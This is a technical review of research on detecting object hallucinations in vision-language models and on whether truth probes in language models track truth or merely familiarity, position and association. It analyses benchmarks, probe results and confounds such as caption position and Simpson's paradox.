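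Published figures on co-occurrence mostly give the share of invented objects that were expected, rather than the share of expected objects that were invented. In Li and colleagues' data, the 30 most frequent of COCO's 80 categories made up about 70% of the objects that models invented. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) reports that 20% and 16% of the invented objects in two sets of captions were whichever object co-occurred most often in the training set with something the caption had already named. But real objects are mostly common too, and they also appear with the objects they usually accompany. Without the same percentages for objects mentioned correctly, we can't tell how well co-occurrence would identify the invented ones.

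*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) finds higher co-occurrence scores in captions with hallucinations than in captions without them. However, the paper defines the score as a sum over a caption's hallucinated objects, so it tends to rise with their number and would be zero for a caption that has none. By contrast, *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which asks models about several objects at once, finds that they are less likely to hallucinate classes that are frequent in training.

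### Plausible and random absent objects

HalluScope, a benchmark by Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measures how much more readily models accept an absent object that fits the scene. It has two sets of 3,000 COCO images, and asks about one present object, one random absent object and one plausible absent object per image. To choose the plausible one, Khayatan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of every pair of objects,

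$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is high when two objects appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They added up each candidate's PMI with everything in the image and took the highest-scoring object that their software judged absent. For a picture of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap, and the random object was a statue. Because PMI divides out how common each object is, it separates co-occurrence from frequency better than a raw count does.

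The table gives the share of wrong answers about absent objects, for the set built from COCO's own object labels.

| Model | Random object | Plausible object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Plausible objects produced three to seven times as many errors. Some of the difference may come from mistakes in the labels. An object detector and a second vision-language model decided which objects were absent, and at a baseball game they are far more likely to have missed a cap than a statue, so a few of the answers marked wrong were probably right.

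Ratios between three and seven are well below the ratio of about 28 at which the sign flips in the worked example. If captions had the same ratios, mentions of unexpected objects would be less reliable than mentions of expected ones. The ratios are probably different in captions, because a question names the unexpected object, whereas a model writing a caption would have to mention it unprompted.

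The wording of a question can add to the effect. When Khayatan and colleagues asked about a detail of an absent object, such as the logo on a cap that wasn't in the image, LLaVA-1.5 rejected the false premise in only 6% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, in 65%.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced pictures with noise and found that models still averaged more than 95% on questions about normal scenes. Part of this result may be trivial, since one type of question asks whether the scene is counterintuitive, and the answer for a normal scene is presumably always no. Either way, a probe's 95% accuracy on such questions is not evidence that it uses information from the image.

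### Position in the caption

For captions, the best-studied cue that doesn't require the image is an object's position in the text. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed in 2018 that captioning models tended to place invented objects towards the end of the sentence. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length itself is the cause. They either cropped each image to about a third of its area, or added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. They attribute this to the model running out of objects it has recognised and filling in the rest from context. The objects it fills in are fairly stable across prompts. When they gave the model five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared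 in more than one of the five responses.

Chen and colleagues, a group at Princeton, used position as a detector in its own right. They had six open models caption 5,000 COCO images, labelled the first mention of each object with CHAIR, and compared position with seven detection methods that need no training. Two use only the output: the probability of the word and the entropy of the distribution it came from. The other five read internal signals:

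- Internal Confidence decodes the image tokens through the model's output layer and takes the highest probability that any of them gives to the object word.
- Contextual Lens takes the greatest similarity between the word's hidden state and any image token.
- GLSim combines the word's similarity to the best-matching image tokens with its similarity to the end of the prompt.
- SVAR adds up the attention from the word to the image.
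- PAS adds up the attention from the word to the earlier words of the caption.

Position divided by caption length had an average AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.813 for SVAR, the best internal method. The results differed between models.

| Model | Position alone | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.840 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.846 | 0.834 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 (PAS) |
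| InternVL2-8B | 0.778 | 0.810 (SVAR) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.742 | 0.793 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.727 | 0.802 (GLSim) |

Position does about as well as any internal signal for the LLaVA and InstructBLIP models, which all use Vicuna as their language model. For the other three models, it trails by 0.03 to 0.08. On Objects365, it averages 0.665, against 0.714 for GLSim. On two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, it is again close to the best method, at 0.778 against 0.787. Dividing position by caption length requires the finished caption, so a detector that works while the model writes would have to use the raw position, which averages 0.797 on the original six models.

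Position is blind in that it can be computed without the image or the hidden states, but the order of a caption still depends partly on the image. Chen and colleagues suggest that models mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. A high score for position therefore shows that a detector can do well without reading whether an object is present, but it doesn't show how much the order depends on the image.

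### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

A detection score can correlate with position without depending on it. To test for dependence, Chen and colleagues took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted every sentence before the one that mentioned the object. This moves the object to the start of the caption but also removes the earlier content. So in a second version, they removed the content but roughly kept the position by replacing each earlier sentence with filler of similar length that fits any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

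If $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{replace}}$ are the drops in the hallucination score, the share due to position is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}} - \Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, this was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal Confidence did not change because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption.

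The two highest shares make sense given how the scores are computed. PAS sums over all earlier caption words, so it has more terms later in the caption. SVAR measures the total attention on the image. Because attention weights add up to one, a growing caption can take attention away from the image and lower that total.

These percentages describe a change in the score, not a share of its accuracy. A score could shift a lot with position and still rank real objects above invented ones among words at the same position. The percentages also vary by model, and the internal methods depended less directly on position for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4.

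The methods based on output probabilities changed in the opposite direction or not at all. A word tends to be less predictable without its context, so these methods are more likely to flag it. For example, "sink" would be less predictable without the sentence about the kitchen. These methods are sensitive to how well a word fits the text, but they do not use position as a shortcut.

### What happens with a blank image

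Chen and colleagues next fed the captions back into the models with a plain gray image in place of the photograph. If the model still predicted the hallucinated object at that point in the text, they classed the hallucination as language-based. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, all the internal methods beat the output-based ones on language-based hallucinations, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). Random guessing would score 0.23, the hallucination rate. On the remaining hallucinations, where the image made a difference, the internal methods had no advantage, and the output-based ones beat some of them by up to 0.11.

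Chen and colleagues tested whether the internal methods catch language-based hallucinations from the lack of support for the word in the image. They recomputed every detection score with the gray image, keeping the original captions and labels, so a method that relies on the image should fail. Internal Confidence and the two output-based methods fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim fell nearly as far. SVAR and PAS hardly changed on LLaVA-1.5-13B and kept most of their performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. However, SVAR lost performance on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, as did PAS on InternVL2.

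Two of the leading methods detect hallucinations on the LLaVA models about equally well whether or not there is a photograph to compare the caption to. The methods are therefore not comparing the word with the image, although the caption still carries traces of the photograph because the model generated it with the photograph as input.

In the last test, Chen and colleagues changed the order of description by asking models to start with the smallest and least obvious elements, which made hallucinations come much earlier. They compared only objects that appeared in both the new and the original captions. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance, and position did no better than the output-based methods. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now performed best. The drop was smaller on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4.

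### What this implies for trained probes

Chen and colleagues excluded methods that train a classifier, so their percentages do not apply to truth directions. A trained probe might rely on position less than SVAR does, because it can use thousands of numbers instead of one sum. But it might also rely on position more, because training favors any feature that predicts the labels.

Balancing the classes does not remove this incentive. In TruthPrInt's balanced training set, the hallucinated states could still come from later in the caption than the truthful ones. Its labels may even strengthen the link between late position and hallucination, since they rely on reference descriptions, which probably omit the minor objects that captions mention late.

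For the two LLaVA-1.5 models, TruthLens, a trained method, beats the position baseline by about 0.06 on COCO and about 0.05 on Objects365. These comparisons are rough because the captions differ between the studies, but the margin on COCO is far smaller than TruthLens's 0.4 margin over guessing.

Chen and colleagues also found direct evidence that internal signals contain information beyond position. They trained a logistic regression on position and then added the detection scores in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS added nothing. Contextual Lens and GLSim raised AUPRC from 0.53 to 0.61, Internal Confidence raised it to 0.66, and the output-based methods raised it to 0.71. AUROC rose by 0.06 in total, to 0.89. A probe with access to the hidden states could presumably find this extra information too, although some of it is only the model's confidence in the word.

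### A reversal in image attention

Zohrabi and colleagues studied a trained detector, which they call HaloProbe. They began with the common belief that a model's attention to the image is lower when it hallucinates an object. In 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, image attention was indeed lower on average for hallucinated words than for correct ones. But when they compared words at the same position, image attention was at least as high for hallucinated words at most positions. This kind of reversal, in which a trend changes direction when the data is split into groups, is known as Simpson's paradox.

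The reversal is possible because attention to the image declines through the caption and hallucinated words come later. Let $A$ be image attention, $t$ the position, and $y$ the label, with 1 for correct and 0 for hallucinated. The overall average for each label is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

and the weights $p(t \mid y)$ differ between the labels. Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose 80% of correct words and 30% of hallucinated words come early.

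| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Hallucinated words get more attention than other words in both columns, but less overall. A detector that flags words with low attention would do well on these captions only because it flags words late in the caption.

Repetition has a similar effect. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. Zohrabi and colleagues found that the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared when they compared only first mentions at the same position.

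### Training on balanced data

HaloProbe deals with these confounds by learning separately from the caption's structure and the model's internal signals. The external features $x_e$ are position, number of repetitions, and whether the mention is the first. The internal features $x_i$ are three measures of output confidence and attention statistics for each of the model's 1,024 heads, so HaloProbe does not use hidden states directly.

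Zohrabi and colleagues first resampled the training data so that correct and hallucinated words were equally common at every value of $x_e$. Position and repetition then say nothing about the label by themselves. A classifier $f$ trained on this data estimates how much the internal evidence favours one label over the other:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{correct}, x_e)}{P(x_i \mid \text{hallucinated}, x_e)}$$

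A second, much smaller network, $g$, learns from the original data how often a word with given external features is correct. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x_i, x_e) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

For example, suppose the internal evidence counts somewhat against a word, with $f = 0.3$. If 95% of words at that position are correct, the combined probability that the word is correct is 89%. If only 60% are correct, it is 39%. The caption's structure still affects the result, but as a separate term that one can inspect or leave out.

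To see which features matter, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of them with random noise.

| Features left intact | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.935 |
| Attention and output confidence | 0.921 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 0.817 |
| None | 0.501 |

With no usable features, the detector classified 84.6% of words correctly, because most words are not hallucinated. The gap between 0.817 and 0.935 is good evidence that internal signals carry predictive information beyond caption structure. The 0.921 is harder to interpret, because attention changes steadily with position, and a network given 4,096 attention statistics can probably recover a word's position from them.

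Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the test data by position, so that a detector using only position would have an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC of the internal classifier, trained in the ordinary way, fell from 0.922 to 0.876. Position helps this detector, but most of its ability to rank real objects above invented ones does not depend on it. This is the best available estimate of how much a trained detector's performance depends on position, though it comes from one model and one kind of internal feature. It is much lower than the shares for SVAR and PAS would suggest.

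Balanced training barely changed these rankings, with an AUROC of 0.877 on the same test, but it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%. Balancing seems mainly to have improved the placement of the threshold, and there is little sign that the classifier learned to use different evidence.

Hallucinations are hardest to detect when a word's position is misleading. Zohrabi and colleagues selected hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and correct words from positions 110 to 130. An ordinary classifier got 52.7% of them right on average, barely above chance. HaloProbe got 62.3%, even though its estimate from caption structure pushes towards the wrong answer in these cases. A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 on ordinary captions can therefore be nearly useless on words whose position is atypical for their label, much as the hypothetical score $P + 2E$ failed on every incongruent item.

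HaloProbe balances position and repetition, but not how expected an object is in the scene. It matches a hallucinated fork next to a plate with a correctly named fork next to a plate only if both come at the same point in the caption. The classifier can still learn that hallucinated objects fit the scene better or worse than real ones, to the extent that attention and confidence reflect this. One could add a co-occurrence score to $x_e$ without changing the derivation.

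### Probes that read only the text

One can measure how well a caption's wording alone predicts hallucinations by training a probe on a language model that receives the caption but not the image. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested twelve detectors, including such a probe, on mentions that do not claim an object is present, such as the people in "a bench for people to sit on". They set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of ordinary correct mentions.

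The text-only probe flagged 46% to 60% of the non-claims, depending on which of five models wrote the captions. Probes on the middle-layer hidden states of the captioning models, which were given the image, flagged 51% to 63%. The two kinds of probe also made similar mistakes. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each flagged 66% of the objects that appear only in a picture or logo. The text-only probe flagged only 19% of the objects that the caption explicitly denies, and the hidden-state probe flagged 28%.

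A high rate of flags would not by itself be evidence that a probe fails to track presence, because many of these objects really are absent. But the similarity suggests that hidden-state probes respond largely to phrasing that a reader could recognise without the picture. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the newer models word mentions of absent objects in a distinctive way, even when those mentions make no claim, and that detectors pick up on this wording.

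But the text does not seem to account for everything. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) ran each generated text through the same model again without the image and compared each word's probability with its original one. A word that is just as probable without the image depends little on it. Adding the text-only probabilities only modestly improved detectors that already used summary statistics of the probabilities computed with the image.

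## Do truth directions in text-only models track truth or familiarity?

With text-only models, researchers can vary truth and plausibility separately by rewriting a sentence. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. A direction should score the finished sentence low if it tracks truth and high if it tracks plausibility. Because there is no image, a correct score can come only from what the model learned in training and from the wording.

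### True statements and likely text

Marks and Tegmark designed their 2023 datasets to help separate truth from familiarity. Each set follows a single template, such as "The Spanish word X means Y" or "x is larger than y", and some sets have a partner in which every statement is negated. Truth correlates with the probability of the text at 0.95 in the Spanish set and at −0.89 in its negated partner. They also made a control set of 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

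A probe trained on the control set learns to tell likely text from unlikely text. It classified the Spanish statements accurately, because the likely statements there are nearly always the true ones, but it did worse than chance on sets where likelihood and truth conflict. A plausibility direction is therefore a poor truth detector. The experiment doesn't rule out that a direction trained on true and false statements also tracks plausibility.

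Adding negated statements to the training data stops a probe from relying on how closely two names, such as Beijing and China, are associated. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements generalized better, mostly because they improved on negated Spanish statements. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, but the probes may still have learned plausibility rather than truth, since the two have a correlation of 0.95.

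Association and truth also seem to emerge in different layers. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one that does so for their negations, as it would be if the model represented only how closely the two names in a statement are associated. In later layers, the two directions line up.

### Editing the hidden states

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect what the model says. They showed it a few Spanish statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one, and shifted the hidden states at the end of the new statement along a probe's direction. With $D$ as the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, the effect on false statements is

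$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as readily as true ones. The table gives this effect and the corresponding effect for true statements, using difference-of-means directions from five training sets.

| Training set | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
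|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark call the plausibility direction (last row) a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. It was weaker than the direction from cities and their negations, but it did slightly better than the other three truth directions at getting the 70B model to accept false statements.

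All these edits used non-negated Spanish statements, where making a statement look more probable would have almost the same effect as making it look true. Running the same edit on the negated statements would separate these two effects. The best evidence in the table that the truth directions track more than plausibility is the last column, where they reach at least 0.89 and the plausibility direction reaches 0.27. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe, because the statements are simple and uncontroversial.

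*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way that training to predict text could produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then recognizing whether the preceding statements are true helps the model predict what follows. The toy model memorized individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false only much later. A direction that arises this way would presumably mark whether a statement matches what the model has memorized, so it would also mark a false association as true if the model had learned it well.

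### When the model's own associations are wrong

The false statements in Marks and Tegmark's data contradict facts that the models had very likely learned. A hallucination is harder to detect from a model's hidden states, because it is the model's own best guess. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that during hallucinations, hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling information about the subject, and only weakly reflect whether the answer is right.

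They took 12,293 queries about people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed each query with their most probable answer. For every wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that the model could no longer draw on the name directly, and compared the output distribution before the block, $p$, with the one after it, $q$. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

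$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero if the name makes no difference. The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers, and errors count as associated hallucinations above it and unassociated hallucinations below it. An associated hallucination might place Barack Obama's birth in Chicago because the two names often occur together. In an unassociated one, the model produces a plausible name or date that depends little on the subject. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

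The model's hidden states for associated hallucinations look much like those for correct answers. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token states is about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated hallucinations. It is about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, because their states still mostly reflect the template of the question. The silhouette coefficient, which is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, is 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations and 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones.

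Detection follows the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
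| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's last-token probe reached 0.63 and 0.92. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors are associated, so a LLaMA probe that kept both of its scores would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on the natural mixture. A reader couldn't tell from that figure how badly the probe does on the associated errors.

The last row, popularity, is a blind baseline. It is measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, which are available without running the model, and it scores within 0.06 of the best hidden-state probe on unassociated errors. Popularity plays much the same role here as word position in captions.

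Popularity also helps to explain the two kinds of error. Among the least popular people, LLaMA's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated hallucinations and 94% unassociated hallucinations. Among the most popular, they were 52%, 14% and 34%. Excluding unassociated hallucinations, about 17% of answers were wrong for the least popular people (a rough figure, because it comes from small rounded percentages) and about 21% for the most popular. Familiarity with a person therefore predicts whether the model has something to recall about them, but it barely predicts whether what the model recalls is correct.

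Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline questions they would get wrong. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. When the training errors were unassociated, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused associated errors at almost the same rate as questions it had originally answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When the training errors were associated, it refused only 33% of new associated errors.

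### Does the labeling build in the result?

The result is partly circular, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much the answer depends on the subject and then found that signals related to this dependence differ between the two groups. They concede this for attention, writing that blocking it should have a strong effect given how they made the labels. They reply that they also corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, which the labeling did not involve, and that both corruptions again affected correct answers and associated errors alike.

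This helps less than it seems to, because information about the subject starts at the name and moves through attention to the last token. If blocking the middle of this route changes the answer a lot, damaging either end will usually change it too.

A hypothetical case helps show how much the labeling could explain. Suppose wrong answers depend on the name exactly as much as correct ones do, and half of each fall above the threshold. A score that measures only this dependence, and treats more of it as a sign of truth, has an AUROC of 0.5 over all errors, which is no better than chance. Splitting the errors at the threshold makes the same score look good on the unassociated errors, which all lie in the lower half (AUROC 0.75), and bad on the associated ones, which all lie in the upper half (AUROC 0.25).

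The labeling alone could therefore produce much of the gap for a fixed score, such as the probability of the answer. A trained probe, however, could learn that associated errors depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. By treating stronger dependence as a sign of error, it would reach 0.75 in this example. The actual probes on hidden states and attention reached 0.58 to 0.69. The labeling should have made the associated errors easier for them to detect, so their poor performance looks like a real finding. Even the 0.69 may not be a truth signal, since some of it could come from the same cue.

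The labeling also did not guarantee that 84% of the errors would fall below the average for correct answers, so LLaMA's wrong answers do seem to depend less on the subject.

For these queries, the claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall is well supported, though the tests cover four facts about people and two fairly small models. The claim is also compatible with Marks and Tegmark's results. A direction that marks agreement with the model's memory would separate "The city of Chicago is in Canada" from a true statement, because the false statement contradicts what the model has memorized. It would fail on the model's own confident mistakes, because those agree with its memory. The model also produces the invented objects in its captions, so the errors Cheang and colleagues studied are a closer comparison than Marks and Tegmark's false statements.

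### Changing the wording

If a truth direction relies on memory, it may also depend on wording that resembles the training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by changing how statements look while keeping what they mean. They added typos or stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. To measure how unusual the result is for a model, they used perplexity,

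$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

which is low when the model finds each of the $N$ tokens $u_i$ probable given the preceding ones. For a model whose training data is public, perplexity was higher for text whose six-token sequences were rarer in that data ($\rho = -0.69$).

They then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity across the altered versions of each dataset. The table gives the line's slope for Llama 3.1 8B with three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether the statement is correct.

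| Method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Neural-network probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Asking the model | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

True-False contains short factual statements, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other two are multiple-choice tests. On True-False, all three methods started at 0.96 or higher and declined as perplexity rose. Restricting MMLU to questions the model answered correctly made no real difference to the decline.

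The size of the slopes is harder to interpret than their sign. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardized, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a standardized slope with one predictor, so they must be on another scale. Gemma-3 4B is an exception, with no clear negative slope. Its neural-network probe had slopes of −0.07 on True-False and +0.29 on MMLU, each with a standard error as large as the value. Its linear probe's slopes are 0.00 with standard errors of zero, which looks more like a probe that failed to learn than like perfect robustness.

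Haller and colleagues trained a fresh probe on every altered dataset. This matters because an old probe can fail on misspelled statements even when the hidden states still separate true from false, for instance if the separation now lies along a different direction. A fresh probe would find that new direction. When it fails as well, the information itself has become harder to recover. (They did keep the layer that had worked best on the original text, so another layer might still have it.)

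Retraining makes the negation result less informative, though. Negating every statement left the probes' AUROC unchanged, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations are robust to negation. But negation flips every label in the set, so a retrained probe that relied on close association could do as well as before by learning the opposite sign, treating "Paris" and "France" together as evidence that a statement is false.

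The decline does not by itself show that truth directions track familiarity. Typos make both true and false statements less familiar, and the distance between the two groups shrinks. Separating them therefore seems to depend on familiar wording, but that doesn't mean the probe measures familiarity. In the weighted sum from the start, the weight on truth would depend on familiarity. A simpler explanation is that a typo in a city's name makes it harder for the model to retrieve the fact.

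Perplexity also explains some of the results poorly. Translation hardly raised perplexity but sharply lowered AUROC. The MMLU topics with the most predictable text were not the most robust. History questions, for example, have low perplexity but some of the steepest declines, perhaps because they include long passages.

### Negation and other logical forms

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the more demanding test of negation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applied them, without retraining, to the negated versions. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Four types of probe gave similar results on the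 stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the models, not the probes.

A threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds, because negation reverses the relation between association and truth, so a probe that tracked only association would score well below it. A score above 0.5 therefore means that something like truth outweighs association, though association may still have some weight.

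The probes also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or", though more weakly for "or" on three of the topics. This is an easier test than negation, because joining two plausible claims usually gives a more plausible sentence than joining two implausible ones. With random weights in place of its trained ones, Llama-3.1-8B gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the probes detect something the model learned, which could still be truth, association or both.

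Bao and colleagues also tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which makes it a useful filter, though it missed most of the errors. Because the answers were sampled at random from the model's distribution, many of the wrong ones were probably low-confidence answers, so the probe may have detected low confidence.

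*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation for why truth probes generalize in some cases but not others. It compares probes for five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, and for several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one type often transferred poorly to another, but a single probe trained on all of them did well. This suggests that the hidden states contain both general and narrow truth directions, and that the training data determines which one a probe finds. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the hidden states vary, almost perfectly predicted how well one probe would work on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.98$). Editing hidden states along the narrow directions also changed the model's output more than editing them along the general ones.

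*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the true answer in every training example is also the answer the context prescribes. No fitting method can distinguish the two labels on such data. The resulting probe can fail on other data, even though another linear probe could still recover the truth from the same states.

### Invented places and outdated beliefs

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared familiar and unfamiliar statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. The familiar ones were about well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and the unfamiliar ones used made-up names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They placed 100 such statements before a question about a real fact and counted how often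 a model stopped calling the fact true. Across 21 models, the median rate for facts about cities was 51% to 53% after the made-up names and 17% to 27% after the fiction. For word definitions, it was 49% to 67% after the made-up names and 29% to 34% after the fiction.

They also retrained probes with these statements relabeled as true. Whichever statements were relabeled, the probes reclassified fewer than 8% of the real facts from true to not true. But a probe that ignored the new labels on the invented statements could also keep classifying the real facts as true, so this result does not show that truth and familiarity occupy different directions. The evidence is firmer that unfamiliar text in the prompt disturbs the models' answers more than familiar fiction does.

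Outdated beliefs give a better comparison, because they are familiar and false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures and scored false statements with truth probes. The figure would have accepted some of these statements, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and rejected others on the same topics.

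Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character as historical figures raised the truth score of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Statements that are true today and were accepted at the time scored 0.86. The false beliefs also stayed close to false claims that the figures would have rejected, and a probe trained to separate these two groups found a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

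Many books cover nineteenth-century physics, so a score that only tracked familiarity should have placed the aether well above a falsehood that nobody held. The probes also barely changed when the model began to respond as if the claim were true. This is some of the better evidence that a truth direction can track more than familiarity or what the model is about to output. The evidence isn't decisive, because modern texts that mention the aether usually add that it doesn't exist, which could make the bare claim less probable. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track likelihood or coherence.

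### What carries over to images

In Cheang and colleagues' queries, a correct answer and an associated error both come from memory, and the model may have nothing else to tell them apart. A picture can provide that evidence. If a model writes "fork" after "plate", the two words are equally associated whether or not there is a fork, but only a picture with a fork has patches that show one. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA usually stopped naming an object once its patches were masked, which shows that this evidence affects the output. So although associated errors are poorly detected in text-only models, a vision-language model may still have an internal signal for whether an object is present.

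The closest equivalent to an image in these experiments is a passage of text in the prompt. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain factual statements also work for questions about a supplied passage and for judging summaries of an article. Neither task isolates the model's use of the passage. The model may have already learned the answers to the science questions in training, and the true summaries came from a different source than the hallucinated ones, so a probe could have detected differences in style. A better test would use passages that contradict what the model learned in training, much as a counterfactual image contradicts what usually appears in a scene.

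Cheang and colleagues' division of errors applies more directly to vision-language models. An invented fork beside a plate resembles an associated hallucination, and an invented object with no connection to the scene resembles an unassociated one. If a probe mainly detects whether the model is drawing on a strong association, it should flag the unassociated objects but miss the associated ones. If it detects whether the object is present, it should flag both. TruthPrInt and TruthLens report averages over all invented objects, which cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

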